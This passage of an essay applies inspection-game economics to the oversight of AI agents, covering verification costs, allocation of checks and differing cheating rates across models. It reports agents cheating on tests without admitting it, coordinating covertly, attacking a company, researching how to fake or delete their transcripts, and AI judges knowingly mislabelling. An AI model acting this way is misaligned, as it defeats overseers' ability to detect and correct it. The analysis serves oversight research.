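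The argument is theoretical, and its cost curves are assumptions. A verification cost that stays high is also different from one that rises. c rises only if each output takes more effort to check, most obviously because outputs get longer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the number of human checkpoints as growing in proportion to the size of the task. If agents took on tasks that were 30% longer each year, the overseer would face the scenario in the first table.

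Longer transcripts can also lower the detection probability. Kouremetis and colleagues used a language model to look for cheating in transcripts, but it missed more in those with over 100 messages. They had to add a pattern search, a second reading and a human reviewer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes similar extra work. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

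Agents may also hide what they do. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately on a hacking benchmark found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents researched how to fake or delete their own transcripts because they wrongly believed the benchmark would check how they had reached their answers. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to work out what had happened. An ordinary check costs far less than investigating a major incident, but the case gives some idea of how expensive oversight can become when agents cooperate and tamper with the evidence.

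Ratios of checking cost to production cost need careful interpretation, since a low production cost can make them large. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured both costs for false news articles written by AI models and fact-checked by an AI agent. An article by Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost 1.4 cents to write and 17.9 cents to check, a ratio of 13. For two cheaper models the ratio was over 100, mainly because an article cost only about 0.1 cents to write. Checking cost between 17 and a little over 20 cents whichever model wrote the article.

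So cheaper writing raises the ratio without raising c. But if the overseer's budget is a fixed share of what the developer spends on producing outputs, the budget per output falls with the cost of writing. A committed overseer can then become unable to deter violations, even though no check has become more expensive.

*Queue & AI* (2026) adds a reason to expect rising marginal cost. When one reviewer has many outputs waiting, each extra minute spent on one delays all the others. In the paper's model, a longer queue therefore makes reviewers more selective about what they check.

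However, there is good evidence that AI has both lowered c and raised d for some checks. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model was highly effective at recognising reward hacking in code in clear cases, and that hidden tests added little. Anthropic's classifier caught many more dangerous commands than human testers did.

Mathematicians can also reduce the checking they do themselves, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, however long, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), mathematicians used language models to settle a nearly 15-year-old open question about a machine-learning algorithm, and certified the answer with computer algebra. They report that using the models shifted their own effort from finding arguments to verifying them, which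 took a lot of time but far less than producing the proof from scratch would have.

A developer can also remove opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7% without making the agents worse at their tasks. This lowers the gain g, so the overseer needs fewer checks whatever each one costs.

A simple cost comparison leaves out the weaknesses of AI checkers. Catalini and colleagues warn that one AI system may share the blind spots of another. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of july 2026* (2026), a digest of recent research, describes judges based on Claude that knowingly gave wrong labels up to 86% of the time when the right label would have trained away behaviour they endorsed. Such a judge might cost almost nothing to run, but its detection probability would be low, at least in the cases that mattered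 most.

Both sides are probably right, but about different kinds of work. The effort each check takes is falling for code with good tests, formal mathematics and obvious cheating. It is more likely to rise for long projects whose success is hard to define, and AISI includes AI safety research among these. The average effort per check could fall even as the remaining violations become harder to find. Models might also shift towards those violations, much as Franckx's factories chose worse breaches when inspections were expensive.

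Under a discretionary overseer, the violation rate depends on the inspection cost, c, relative to the value of a catch, b. Catches may become more valuable if agents do more important work, and if b also grew by 30% a year, the violation rate would stay at 5%. A higher b wouldn't help a committed overseer with a fixed budget, because b doesn't appear in the condition for deterrence.

### Dividing scarce checks between tasks

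An overseer without the resources to deter violations everywhere must choose where to check. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using a *Stackelberg security game* to model attackers who can switch targets. A defender commits to a random allocation of limited resources across several targets. The attacker observes the odds that each target is defended and strikes the one with the highest expected payoff. The US air marshals, the US Coast Guard and Los Angeles airport have used such games to plan patrols.

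Suppose a model does equal amounts of coding and medical work. An undetected violation gains it 4 in coding and 16 in medicine, and getting caught lowers the payoff by 50 in both. Deterring violations then requires inspecting 8% of the coding work and 32% of the medical work, or 20% of the total. Inspecting 20% of each would not deter violations in medicine.

If rising costs reduce the average checking rate to 15%, the overseer can no longer deter both kinds of violation, but it can check slightly more than 27% of medical outputs and slightly less than 3% of coding outputs. An attacker then expects a payoff of about 2.5 from either kind, but slightly more from coding, so it attacks the coding work, where a failure probably does less harm.

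Kim and colleagues suggest three uses. A developer could audit the human ratings that train a model, in case somebody has corrupted them. It could also assign reviewers to different fields before releasing a model, or choose which of several models should handle each task. They want allocations to be based on *tail risk*, the chance of rare but very large losses, instead of average error. Medicine might then get more reviewers than coding, even if the model fails more often at coding.

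The paper is a proposal without experiments, and it acknowledges that the payoffs would be hard to estimate. It treats people and institutions as the strategic players and deliberately doesn't attribute agency to the AI model. That choice matters in the example because a security game's attacker strikes one target, while a trained model works in both fields. Under the 27% and 3% split, the model would gain more by violating than by complying in both. The reduced budget could deter a learned optimizer's violations only in coding, so the developer would have to find more money to oversee medical work or give the model less of it.

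### Different models under the same tests

The formula c/(db) depends on the inspected party only through how hard its violations are to detect. Models that faced the same overseer for long enough should therefore have similar violation rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI testing company Gray Swan, shows that the rates differ widely. Its benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Some of the rates in the table come from the tracker and the rest from Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

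The last column uses the earlier scenario, in which a check costs 5 at first and 30% more each year. It assumes that the model's violation rate never changes and that a check always finds a violation if there is one.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | When a discretionary overseer would stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Would never start |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Would never start |
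| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Would never start |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | After 1.8 years |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | After 4.0 years |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | After 5.0 years |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | After 8.8 years |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | After 9.6 years |

The highest rate, 62.8%, is nearly eighty times the lowest, 0.8%, and a gap that large is clear even from imprecise figures. Small differences mean little, since Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which includes the 5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. A user who switched from the worst model to the best would prevent more violations than any realistic change in inspection could.

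Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so the models can't have adapted to them. The models' rates reflect what each developer did in training, including whatever checks it ran. AISI likewise found no clear relation between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

The last column also gives a way to test whether the inspection game applies. If a model adapts to its overseer, it should commit more violations as inspection costs rise, while the inspection rate stays the same. If its violation rate is fixed, the overseer should stop inspecting. More violations go undetected in either case.

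### Gains and penalties after training ends

During training, the score determines both the gain g and the penalty f. After release, the model's weights normally stay the same, so what happens to one output doesn't make the next more or less likely to break the rules. It is then unclear what would count as a gain or a penalty.

A model might carry beliefs about what its graders reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, and another copy on documents implying that it rewards honesty. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

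A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Reinforcement learning apparently made the model more responsive to what it believed about its grader. These versions had no safety training, so the released model may have been less responsive.

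Penalties stated in a prompt can also reduce cheating. In the experiments by Kouremetis and colleagues, 22 models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when their instructions didn't mention cheating. A plain request to solve the puzzles legitimately reduced this to 18.6%, and a warning that someone was monitoring the test and that cheating meant automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. The warning also listed the forbidden actions in more detail, so the threat may not account for the whole reduction. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 65.2% to zero, while Qwen3 Coder Next's stayed at 17.4% throughout.

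Under the warning, cheating by web search fell from 161 cases to 25, but cases of searching the test system for answers rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this for the first time. The numbers are small, but one would expect this kind of shift if a penalty deterred only some of the available violations.

If a released model acts on its beliefs about inspection, it is deterred by the inspection rate it expects. An overseer could quietly halve its checks and see no change in violations for months. Violations would rise with the next version if the developer trained it on work that had been checked less often. The game therefore describes a series of models better than it describes any one of them, and the time between releases limits how fast the violation rate can respond.

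An increase in the time or effort needed for checking is a problem even if the violation rate doesn't respond to it. In Lijo's model, a person checks drafts for ordinary mistakes made by an AI that has no incentives. Finding a mistake takes 5 minutes on average, correcting it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600 minutes later. The best policy lets through mistakes in 0.85% of drafts, however unreliable the AI is, unless it makes so few mistakes that checking isn't worthwhile. If finding a mistake took 30% longer each year, that share would reach 1.9% after three years.

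### Copies that fail together

A transport company's thousands of passengers each decide separately whether to pay. But copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a violation that is worthwhile for one copy will often be worthwhile for the others.

Repetition can help the overseer. If 50 of 1,000 outputs contain the same violation and reliable checks cover a random 20%, the chance of missing all 50 is about one in 70,000. Once the overseer finds one, it can search the remaining outputs for the same violation. In training, a penalty for one answer also affects every copy of the model, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

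Shared weights are more dangerous when the check has a blind spot. A detection probability of 50% could mean that every violation has an even chance of escaping, or that the check always catches one common kind of violation and never catches another. In the running example, an inspection rate of 40% could still deter violations in the first case. In the second, no inspection rate would deter the kind that the check misses, and training would move all the copies towards it.

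Copies may also act for each other's benefit. METR found that some agents in the Hugging Face attack ran experiments that risked failing their own task, because the results would help the group. Suppose such an experiment is worth 10 to the agent and 1 to each of 100 others. An agent that counts the whole benefit gains 110, so a penalty of 50 can't deter it even if the overseer checks everything. The overseer would have to treat the group as a single party, for instance by stopping every run when it catches one agent, and also prevent unapproved communication.

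### Violations that cannot be undone

An average violation rate makes sense when violations do similar amounts of harm. A transport company can lose 5% of its fares every year and stay in business, but a deleted database may be unrecoverable. AISI notes that the harm from cheating could grow even if its rate stayed the same, because more capable models may find more damaging ways to cheat.

There are no good figures for how often this happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier rated 121 of its 3,607 incidents (3.4%) as irreversible or critically harmful and about 41% as harmless. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a disaster than a nuisance. If the same 3.4% share applied to the scenario's violations, a 5% violation rate would produce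 an average of 1.7 severe cases per 1,000 outputs, with an 82% chance of at least one in that many outputs.

The inspection game can include such cases if the overseer treats them as a separate kind of violation with a much larger b. But a larger b helps prevent them only through deterrence, and an inspection after the event can't restore the data. The overseer therefore needs to check irreversible actions before the agent takes them. This may be affordable even when general inspection isn't. If one output in 100 contains an irreversible action, checking all of these costs 0.05 per output at the starting price, compared with 1 for checking a random fifth of all outputs. But irreversible actions are difficult to recognise in advance, since an ordinary-looking command may delete something that another team still needs.

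### Models that would comply anyway

An inspection game requires someone who would break the rule if they stood to gain from it. A model whose only aim is to do the task is like the "habitual compliers" in the tax model of Graetz and colleagues, and no change in the overseer's cost c will make it violate. evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

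Better training might produce more models of this kind. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent and test training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced each problem, including on tests the agents hadn't used, and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. If such improvements last, they could lower violations without more inspections.

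It is hard to tell from good behaviour alone whether a model is outside the game. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model that follows its developer's intentions and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. They may differ only when no grader is present or the grader makes a mistake. A low cheating rate on a test might also mean that the model had little to gain from cheating, since an honest attempt at an easy task usually succeeds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

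An overseer who hopes to stop inspecting therefore needs to inspect many drafts first. By Lijo's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective requires 352 checks without a failure. By the same formula, a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 checks. Those would cost 150,000 at the scenario's starting price and about 330,000 three years later.
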